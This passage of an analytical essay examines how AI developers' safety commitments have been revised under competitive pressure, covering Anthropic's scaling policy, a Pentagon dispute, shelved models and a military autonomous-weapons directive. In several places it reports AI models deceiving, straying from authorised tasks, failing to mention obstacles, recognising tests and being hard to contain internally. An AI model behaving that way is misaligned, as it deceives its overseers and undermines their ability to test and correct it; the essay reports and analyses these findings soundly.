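Karnofsky says the policy was never supposed to make Anthropic stop while its rivals continued. His 2024 paper on if-then commitments included an escape clause for that case, and from October 2024 the policy did too. Under the clause, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

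Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, conclude that the old commitments were all conditional in principle. That is a fair description of version 2, but they also note that the 2023 exception, for extreme emergencies, was much narrower. The promise therefore shrank in two steps. Version 3.0 mostly moves a condition from a footnote in version 2.2 into the main text, but it turns the nearly unconditional promise to pause in the 2023 policy into advice for the industry.

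The default has also changed. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from a high standard, which it could lower if competitors fell short. It now starts from a lower standard, which it will raise if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. This matters most when Anthropic cannot tell what its competitors are doing. Without that information, it had no grounds for lowering its safeguards under version 2, and it has no duty to raise them under version 3.0. Anthropic expects to lack the information in many cases, so the default will often determine which standard applies.

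Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* collects some evidence of what employees told people about the policy, which is a separate question from what its text allowed. When a critic complained that the first policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic had evidently not read it. Hubinger now says that he was describing where the lines were, not promising that they would never move. Oliver Habryka, who runs a forum where much of this dispute took place, reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Ulysses passing the Sirens. Habryka says that Karnofsky had always been more guarded.

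Karnofsky is right that Anthropic had reserved a way out in its wording. But the critics have the better case about the impression Anthropic gave, and Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for it.

### Trust, and what the rewrite gained and lost

Many of the critics do not want the old policy back. Habryka calls it unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thinks people should hold the company accountable for breaking its promises. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, takes a similar position. He thanks Anthropic for announcing the change in advance instead of waiting until it needed to break the promise. But he thinks people had relied on that promise, and that a good reason to break it does not undo the harm. He also rejects the idea that dropping the pause was a natural development of a "living document", a phrase that would normally suggest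 adjusting the safeguards.

Ruben Bloom, another critic Mowshowitz quotes, describes a longer pattern. In 2022, employees reassured Bloom that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. When that no longer held, they pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy instead. Karnofsky suspects there is some truth in such complaints, but says he has seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what to whom, and who made important decisions because of it.

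The learning view tends to omit how revising one commitment affects later ones. If people expect a developer to withdraw any promise that becomes burdensome, they will rely less on its next one, and competitors will have less reason to match it. A revision can therefore make the new policy less useful even when it reflects something true the developer learned about the old one.

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the rewrite and became more positive as they studied it. They argue that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which in the company's view would mean losing its place at the frontier. It could keep the promise and invoke the escape clause, which would tempt it to describe every added risk as small. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures. They prefer the third option. They note that Anthropic lowered none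 of its existing protections, and that no other leading developer explained its decisions about internal models in such a structured way.

However, Williams and Freund also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, but admitting high risk in a report and justifying the decision to proceed probably will not. Competitors may also copy the weaker commitments without the reports. And Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and, in most cases, decides what to redact. Williams and Freund suggest modest additions that would have helped, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals or required board approval for the most capable models. Competition alone doesn't easily explain why Anthropic left such measures out, since they would hardly have slowed it down.

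### Telling learning from rationalising

A company may give the same explanation for revising a safety commitment whether it has learned something or is making excuses. Better evidence is whether the company stated its reasons before they became convenient, sometimes tightens its rules, revises them when no pending decision depends on the change, and replaces what it removes with something equally strong.

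Anthropic's record on stating its reasons is mixed. The competitor clause was public sixteen months before the rewrite, but version 2.2 kept the original description of the promise three months after Karnofsky had begun arguing internally for dropping it, so outsiders had little warning. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that a "collective action problem" had driven the change, while Karnofsky says that he was mainly correcting design flaws. The learning view explains the part of the rewrite that followed from discovering that a biological test gives ambiguous results, since that is learning about safety. It explains much less well the part that followed from concluding that competitors will not stop, which is a response to pressure even if the conclusion is correct.

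The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, shows that later revisions have both tightened and loosened the policy. Version 3.1, in April 2026, made explicit that Anthropic could pause even when the policy did not require it, and specified that the threshold for automated research meant doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not merely the productivity of researchers. Later that month, version 3.2 clearly strengthened oversight by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review and approve the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons and the rules for reporting on individual models between Risk Reports.

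Version 3.4, in July, tightened some commitments and loosened others. Anthropic must now disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report, but it need only show the complete report to at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance could read it. The company also narrowed the research threshold again. If progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI, and AI kept it steady, then AI would have doubled the pace. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, though, because it wants to detect runaway acceleration. This definition is defensible, and it also makes the threshold harder to reach. Counting the changes in each direction would miss that the pause mattered much more than most of them.

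The timing looks worse for Anthropic. In the same month that it first activated level 3, it narrowed the list of thieves that level 3 security had to stop. The company argued that the relevant dangers did not depend much on insiders stealing a model, which may be true. The 2026 rewrite was better timed, since Anthropic made it before reaching the higher levels, but those levels were close. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the junior researcher threshold, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later it dropped both that threshold and the affirmative case that went with it. It had at least published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of the same issues.

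The threshold for automated research followed in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than on its current ones. Under the old policy, the nearest equivalent threshold would have required Anthropic to have security against state-backed thieves or pause. The early declaration fits Karnofsky's prediction that a company would assess itself more honestly once a frank answer no longer obliged it to stop. It fits the critics' account equally well, because Anthropic had dropped the requirement less than nine months before it might have applied.

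The replacement safeguards are substantial, but they are not equivalent to a pause. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides the company's case that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe into separate claims, which makes it easier for critics to find the weak ones. It also lists ways the company may be wrong. For example, models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. The report gives outsiders much more to examine than a bare promise did, but it does not oblige Anthropic to hold a model back.

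The Roadmap has also produced results. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October, almost three months early, Anthropic finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons classifiers. The goal was to match everything that participants in its public bounty programme could find, and Anthropic had been only moderately confident of succeeding. Another goal was only to launch some ambitious security projects. Anthropic had done so by April, when it replaced the goal with more detailed ones. The next deadline is 15 January 2027, by which the company plans to publish proposals on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

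Mowshowitz has said that a long pause in which Anthropic gives up something important would prove him wrong about the company. On 30 November 2026, Eadicicco reported a pause in general releases, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes a training delay. Together these might eventually qualify, but it is too early to know how long the pause will last or what the company will give up. Amodei presents the company's recent steps as voluntary and writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that it could build AI safely. That resembles the 2023 promise, but it has no threshold or test by which outsiders could tell when it should take effect.

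## The view that competition and government pressure decide what holds

People who hold the pressure view think that small exceptions result from outside pressure, so arguing over each one or drafting the commitments better won't remove the cause. In their view, a company that is losing customers to a faster rival will relax something. If its staff can't call an approval step unreliable, they will call it slow, and if managers protect that step, they will cut a different one.

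### A prediction made in 2024

In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that scaling policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". A frontier model costs billions of dollars to train, they argued, and the investors and cloud companies that pay for it want a return. They have little reason to back a developer that might finish a model and then refuse to sell it. So even a company founded for safety has to behave like one that maximises profit, or it loses the computing power that keeps it at the frontier. Safeguards that delay or prevent a sale are therefore at risk, while those that also improve the product should survive, since customers like predictable models.

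Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, treats Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite as confirmation of this view. Anthropic's own explanation also supports it. In remarks to TIME quoted by Futurism, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that Anthropic stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators.

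Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said he was mainly correcting design flaws, which seems to count against the prediction. Gallagher thinks his account supports it, because the pressure on staff that Karnofsky described came from the prospect of stopping while competitors kept building. Without competitors, the same clause would have delayed the company but done it little other harm. This argument is mostly persuasive, but it doesn't cover the biology tests, whose results would have been just as ambiguous if Anthropic had been the only developer.

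The word "easily" was less accurate. Anthropic kept the pause clause for nineteen months after the prediction, and Karnofsky needed a year of work to remove it. A company that drops a public promise looks untrustworthy to its staff and customers, has to dismantle the teams and procedures built around the promise, and may face lawsuits if it used the promise to attract investors. These difficulties slowed the change but did not prevent it.

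If competition is the cause, other developers should also have made exceptions to their commitments, and Gallagher describes three that did. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and rated its hacking ability "High", which should have triggered safeguards against the model pursuing its own aims. The company replied that its framework was ambiguous and required those safeguards only for models that could also act independently over long periods, something it had no robust way to test. Google released an upgraded reasoning mode that scored 84.6% on a puzzle benchmark where the earlier model had scored 31.1%. It at first pointed to the earlier model's safety evaluation, then later said it had run further evaluations. xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty, but a week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, arguing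 that the limit did not apply to coding models.

Three companies gave three different excuses within about six months, which is consistent with a common cause. But Gallagher draws these cases from a tracker that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, keeps to catch violations, and nobody has counted the promises the same companies kept under the same pressure.

Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, accepts that the incentives are strong but still blames the companies. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, he argues that they spent years stalling regulation, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. "All of [the AI labs] succumb to the incentives," he said. Unlike Hermle and Leicht, he treats competitive pressure as partly the companies' own doing. By that reasoning,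 a developer can't use the race as an excuse if it also lobbied against rules that would have slowed everyone down.

### Two developers and one safeguard

Two developers can both weaken a safeguard that both would rather keep. Suppose, as an invented example, that each has a business worth 10 while both keep the safeguard. A developer that relaxes it ships sooner and takes business worth 4 from the other. Each time either developer relaxes it, a serious accident also becomes more likely. The added risk costs both developers 2 each, because a disaster would bring lawsuits and public anger on the whole industry.

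| | B keeps the safeguard | B relaxes it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the safeguard** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 4, B gets 12 |
| **A relaxes it** | A gets 12, B gets 4 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

If B keeps the safeguard, A gets 12 by relaxing and 10 by keeping it. If B relaxes, A gets 6 by relaxing and 4 by keeping it. Relaxing is better for A by 2 either way, and the same is true for B, so both relax and end up with 6 each. Neither gains business from the other, and both face the added danger. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises here whenever the harm a developer does to itself by relaxing is more than zero but less than the business it gains.

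More competitors make matters worse. With five developers, each still gains 2 by relaxing, but if all five relax, each bears the added danger from all five and ends up with nothing. According to UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's public policy school, a working paper on the race to advanced AI favours combining limits on the number of competitors with support that gives those remaining room to pursue safety. The paper also finds merit in a government-sponsored project that puts safety ahead of speed.

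A developer that cares only about the public can reach the same result. In a comment on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley imagines a company that thinks AI has about an 80% chance of going well if the company builds it quickly, and 60% if a competitor does. Such a company would expect a good outcome to be less likely if it stopped while its competitors continued.

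The weak point is that the company can't guarantee that it will win. If it has one chance in three of winning, staying in the race raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60% to about 67%. But its presence also speeds up the others, and if that lowers the chance of a good outcome by seven points whoever wins, the benefit is gone. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes this objection to Anthropic's strategy, arguing that the company draws its rivals into a faster race as well as into better safety practices. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) leaves open whether racing more carefully than others can be moral, but argues that anyone who does it takes on a greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

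### What would change the numbers

In the example, relaxing the safeguard brings a net gain of 2, so any penalty above 2 would make both developers keep it. The penalties in force are tiny by comparison. California's law allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which Gallagher compares with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion. The law can also backfire, because it holds developers to a framework they write themselves. Shortly before it took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes that document as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them.

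Rewards for careful companies could work as well as fines. If customers and job candidates preferred a developer that kept the safeguard, one that relaxed it might take business worth only 1 instead of 4, less than the harm it would do to itself. This is roughly what Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, means by a "race to the top". In his November essay, Amodei writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the effect but suspects that candidates may overstate how much they care about a practice to seem a good fit. Whether the effect is enough to preserve a safeguard depends on whether it is larger than the gain from shipping first, and Amodei doesn't estimate its size.

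Repetition also helps developers keep a safeguard. Suppose the two developers face the same choice repeatedly, and each will keep the safeguard until the other relaxes it, then relax for good. A developer that relaxes first gets 12 once and 6 in every later round, compared with 10 in every round if both keep the safeguard. If d is the chance that another round follows, keeping the safeguard is better when 10 > 12 − 6d, or d is above one third. If the rival needs two rounds to notice, the condition becomes 10 > 12 − 6d², or d above about 0.58. So cooperation lasts longer when companies can check on each other quickly, and it breaks down when one of them thinks the race is nearly over. Afterimage, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, similarly expects Anthropic to keep its word on safety unless superintelligence is only months away.

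In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that companies could check, based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would adopt the limits and would not cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. On 4 December Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One difficulty is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later, so a developer could stay under the limit and still build a much more capable model.

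Some kinds of agreement between competitors also raise legal problems. Amodei (2026) wrote in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that they would need government support. By November he was proposing legislation that would let the government block training as well as release, and leave states free to go further in most areas. That is close to what Tegmark says companies should have asked for years ago. Anthropic's record on this is uneven, though. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges a leaked bill drafted by the company not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law.

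### The two uses Anthropic refused the Pentagon

If pressure alone decides which safety commitments hold, a developer can be expected to give way once a safeguard becomes expensive enough to keep. In early 2026, Anthropic did not give way in an expensive dispute with the US Defense Department.

Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, cut its use of Claude, and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products might endanger national security. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. Critics replied that the agreement left wide room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens.

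Anthropic's if-then commitments did not require the refusal, because they dealt with what a model could do, such as helping to make biological weapons, and this dispute was about what a customer could do with a model already in service. Managers decided which uses to prohibit and kept to that decision. The company lost government business as a result, and months of litigation followed, but the refusal also brought some benefit. Axios reports that Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the following days.

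The courts have so far split. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's report *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

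The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was itself a security risk. But a developer needs some such ability to enforce limits on a model after selling it. If the ruling survives, keeping control of its models for safety reasons may disqualify a company as a military supplier.

The dispute is mixed evidence for the pressure view. A competitor stepped in within hours, as the payoff table predicts, so Anthropic's refusal limited its own conduct much more than the military's. But within about a week, the same managers dropped the company's promise to pause, supposedly because of pressure from competitors, and kept their position in this dispute despite heavy pressure from their own government. One possible reason is that the two refused uses were easy to explain to customers and staff, who could reward the company for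 standing firm, while hardly any customer would have noticed a pause clause that had never been used.

### Two models held back

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to a group of organisations, mainly so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. Hacking was not one of the four capabilities in the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so here too managers made a choice that the written thresholds did not require. The company gave up sales to everybody else. Sceptics can fairly answer that withholding a model as too dangerous for general release is also good advertising, and that the company loses little business by waiting while no competitor sells anything comparable.

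OpenAI's decision in September is harder to dismiss as marketing, because the company had to admit that a model had turned out badly. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but Reuters reported on 28 September that it had dropped the release (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

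"Company standards" is a good reason to shelve a model, but it isn't an if-then commitment, because outsiders could not have worked out beforehand which result would stop a release. OpenAI lost its October launch because of the decision, and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. It is less clear what the extra weeks achieved. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces than GPT-6 Astra, but scored about the same on most alignment tests and in two tests more often failed to mention obstacles to its work. Mowshowitz, reviewing the system card (the safety document published with the model), drew attention to a finding that the new model showed more signs of knowing when OpenAI was testing it.

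On the pressure view, competition should push a developer to release a flawed model before a rival takes its customers, but OpenAI didn't release one. The company was still recovering from the Hugging Face incident, though, and another public failure so soon might have hurt it more than six weeks of lost sales. A supporter of the pressure view can therefore explain the decision, although the explanation would be more convincing if it had been given beforehand.

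### A threshold that stopped nothing

Anthropic's policy still has a threshold for AI-accelerated research, which the company considers met if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR estimated on 5 November, from internal data, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. Five days later, Anthropic stated in its stock market filing that it had met the threshold.

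The policy did not require a halt, so the statement did Anthropic little harm. The company began trading on 19 November after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, so investors were evidently not deterred. METR was more critical, saying that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration and that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

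The filing brought a new kind of outside pressure, because a company that misleads investors in a securities filing can end up in court, while misleading the public about its safety policy may bring only bad publicity.

### The delay of November 2026

Pressure was also building inside the companies. On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others said training should stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping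 a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

Anthropic's reply points to a real gap. A company that withholds a model from customers loses sales, but it can still use the model to build the next one. If competition in research matters more than competition for customers, pausing releases does little to reduce the danger and may free up computing power for more research.

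Six days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and news reports disagreed about whether he had paused releases or delayed training. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, attached the six weeks to the release. The essay describes three separate decisions:

- Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment.
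- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The six weeks do not apply to this pause.
- It delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

Anthropic delayed training and paused releases but did not stop its research. The company also said it would try waiting 14 days before using a model that advances the frontier to help develop later ones. Amodei thinks the law should require 60 to 90 days.

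No published threshold required any of this. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided it needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and that it delayed pretraining "proactively", without any incident or credible concern that one had occurred. He called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also gave up some of its capacity to build models. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

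Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the essay but estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate, which comes from a model, is slightly too low. Lifland expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect if Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period of rapid progress, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These forecasts are very uncertain, but they illustrate the difference between how much a delay burdens a company and how much time it gives everyone else.

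Others doubted that the delay set Anthropic back much. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Jacob Young answered that using such a public statement as cover for racing ahead would be egregious, and that someone inside the company would probably expose it. The risk of exposure is some protection, but outsiders still cannot see what Anthropic's training schedule would otherwise have been.

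Hermle and Leicht expected investors to punish a developer that put safety before sales, yet Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced that its next model would be late. The delay shouldn't be credited with the whole rise, because Nolan reports that rumours had spread over the weekend of a breakthrough by Anthropic in defeating encryption, which the company had not confirmed. Still, news of the delay did not cause a sell-off.

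### How much pressure explains

No published if-then commitment forced a company to hold back a model or refuse a customer in any of these cases. This supports the pressure view's claim that written promises have little effect. But managers made real sacrifices several times when nothing in writing required them to, which counts against the idea that they have no choice. Mowshowitz seems about right that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into a good or bad decision in ways that aren't obvious from outside.

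The November delay came amid strong pressure for more caution. More than 100 people had protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Voters had just elected a new Democratic majority in the House of Representatives, and the majority's leader had promised to make AI regulation a priority. OpenAI had also slowed down that autumn because of its own safety problems, so Anthropic would lose less ground by waiting. These events fit the pressure view, but a delay caused by sincere concern would have looked much the same.

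The view is too easy to defend if "pressure" can mean competitors when a company loosens a safeguard and protesters, staff or voters when it tightens one. A useful test requires saying which pressure is strongest before the company decides. Such a test is possible in January, because Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the pretraining delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. If a competitor releases a clearly stronger model before then, the view predicts that Anthropic will judge its progress satisfactory and not extend the delay.

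## Whether a defensive exemption stays within its first limits: autonomous weapons

AI developers have been revising their commitments for only about three years, a short time to see whether exceptions spread. The US Defense Department has a longer record. In November 2012 it issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, which exempted some defensive weapons from its toughest check. The department rewrote the directive in January 2023, and President Trump ordered another rewrite in June 2026. The original exemption was very reasonable, since it let ships shoot down missiles that people are too slow to stop. The learning view predicts that sensible exceptions stay with the cases that justified them, so this exemption should have stayed limited to such defenses.

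### Seconds to stop a missile

Many anti-ship missiles fly just above the waves, where the curve of the earth hides them from a ship's radar until they are close. A radar 20 metres above the water can't detect a missile flying at 5 metres until it is about 28 kilometres away. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, slightly slower than sound, covers that distance in about a minute and a half. One flying at 700 metres a second takes 40 seconds. In that time the crew has to notice the missile, decide that it is hostile and shoot it down, possibly after missing once.

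Phalanx, the last defence, is a rapid-firing gun with its own radars that US warships have carried since 1980. In automatic mode it searches for incoming threats, tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed them. Its effective range is about 1.5 kilometres, which the slower missile crosses in five seconds and the faster one in about two. Nobody could approve each burst in that time, so the crew decides beforehand whether to switch the gun to automatic, and can stop it afterwards.

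Aegis, a much larger system, connects a ship's main radar to its long-range missiles. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how crews set it up. They write rules for which radar tracks count as threats, based on features such as speed and direction, and choose how much a person must do before a launch. In the most automatic setting, Aegis fires at whatever matches the rules unless somebody intervenes.

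Leaving such weapons switched off is dangerous too. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The crew had left the ship's Phalanx on standby.

Supervision became the accepted compromise because it keeps a person responsible without requiring more than a person can do. The Pentagon calls weapons "operator-supervised" if they select and attack targets autonomously while someone watches and can stop them. By Scharre's count, at least thirty countries had such defensive weapons by the mid-2010s.

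### What supervisors have missed

In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, clouds of radar-reflecting strips, to decoy an Iraqi missile. A Phalanx in automatic mode on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, locked on to the chaff and fired, and four rounds hit the Missouri. A Defense Department report on depleted uranium, which the rounds contained, recorded no injuries.

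A much worse accident happened in March 2003, when a US Patriot battery, a land-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, misidentified a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq as an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The battery's operators could have stopped the launch, but according to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, they had about a minute to decide. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later found that Patriot worked largely automatically and that the operators' training had taught them to trust its software.

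Leaving the decision to people doesn't reliably prevent such mistakes either. In July 1988 the crew of USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending.

These accidents suggest that supervision becomes less effective as decisions have to be made faster, though they are a poor argument for abolishing the exemption. A supervisor who has ten seconds to judge one target has little more than one second for each if eight arrive together. The weapon counts as supervised in both cases if the rule requires only that someone is watching.

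### The exemption as first written

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It did not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Unless a weapon was on a short list of exemptions, two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve it before formal development and again before the military fielded it. They had to check, among other things, that the weapon would finish an attack within the time its commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions.

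A supervised weapon could skip senior review if it met several conditions:

- It was for local defence against attacks that were time-critical or meant to saturate the defences, meaning too fast or too numerous for people to handle.
- It did not select people as targets.
- It defended either a fixed installation with people in it or the crewed platform that carried it, such as a ship.

The last condition mattered more than it seems to, because a gun that defends its own ship protects the people who supervise it. They therefore have a strong reason to want it to work properly, and they also have a fair idea of what else is nearby.

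The exemption was fairly narrow in another way, since it removed only the senior review. Exempt weapons still needed ordinary approval and testing, and their design still had to allow for human judgment. The directive also exempted from senior review semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, and autonomous weapons that use non-lethal means, such as electronic jamming, against equipment. It did not cover cyber weapons or mines.

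### The waiver, and a review nobody had needed

A weapon that did not qualify for an exemption could still avoid most of the senior review through a waiver. In cases of "urgent military operational need", the reviewing officials could ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive all the review's requirements except the legal one. The 2012 directive set no time limit on waivers and did not require the Pentagon to tell anyone outside the department about them.

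It is unclear how much difference any of this made, because for years the Pentagon apparently had no weapon to review. In 2019 a spokesperson said that "to date, no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". The military may simply not have been building anything that needed it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, still describes fully autonomous weapons as not yet in widespread development. More worryingly, the definitions and exemptions may have been broad enough to cover everything that programme managers wanted to build. A demanding review may also have worked by deterring them from proposing anything else.

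In January 2023, an official who was asked about reviews would not comment on individual weapons. Congress has since asked for more information. Its defence policy law for 2024 required the Pentagon to explain any change to the directive within 30 days, and the law for 2025 required yearly reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The law for 2026 also required the Pentagon to notify Congress of every waiver within 30 days, with the reason and the expected duration. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the Pentagon doesn't have to tell Congress if it then extends the waiver.

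These laws make the waiver harder to use quietly, but not harder to grant. The notices and reports go to congressional committees, so outsiders still can't easily count the cases.

### Two more things to defend

In January 2023 the Pentagon kept the original defensive exemptions from senior review and added two. The new exemptions covered supervised weapons used for the networked defence of crewed platforms or to defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

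Networked defence lets one ship use another's radar or weapons. A destroyer might shoot down a missile heading for a supply ship that couldn't stop it. The US Navy was linking ships' radars this way long before 2023, so the change partly updated the rule to match existing practice. But the weapon no longer has to be on the platform it defends, and its supervisor may be many kilometres from the people in danger.

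Adding uncrewed vehicles changed the reason for the exemption, which originally accepted some risk of a mistaken attack in order to save a crew with seconds to live. Losing an uncrewed boat may still cost a great deal of money or expose crewed ships that rely on it, but somebody has to weigh that loss against the chance of hitting a fishing boat or a friendly aircraft. Senior review is one place where officials might have done so. Supervision is also harder, because the operator depends on a radio link that an enemy may jam. If the link fails and the weapon keeps choosing targets, nobody can stop it, and it arguably no longer fits the exemption.

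The new text was stricter in other respects. Weapons now had to complete attacks within a geographic area consistent with the commander's intentions, as well as within a set time. According to the Congressional Research Service, this was part of ordinary testing, so it should also have applied to weapons exempt from senior review. The directive also required a new review when a weapon's algorithms, mission, operating environment, targets or likely countermeasures differed substantially from those of the version approved earlier. This prevents a programme from winning approval for a modest weapon and then upgrading it without another review. It probably does less for exempt weapons, which never needed senior approval.

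Officials denied that they had loosened the policy. Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for the update, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and was partly meant to clarify the language (Breaking Defense, 2023). CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* reports that he had praised the directive's basic approach as sound before the rewrite. A later Breaking Defense article notes that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide programmes through the process, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Advocates and experts told the outlet that the changes would help developers.

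Horowitz's description fits the directive as a whole but less so the exemption, because the list of things a supervised weapon could defend without senior review had roughly doubled.

### Human Rights Watch and the Pentagon's answers

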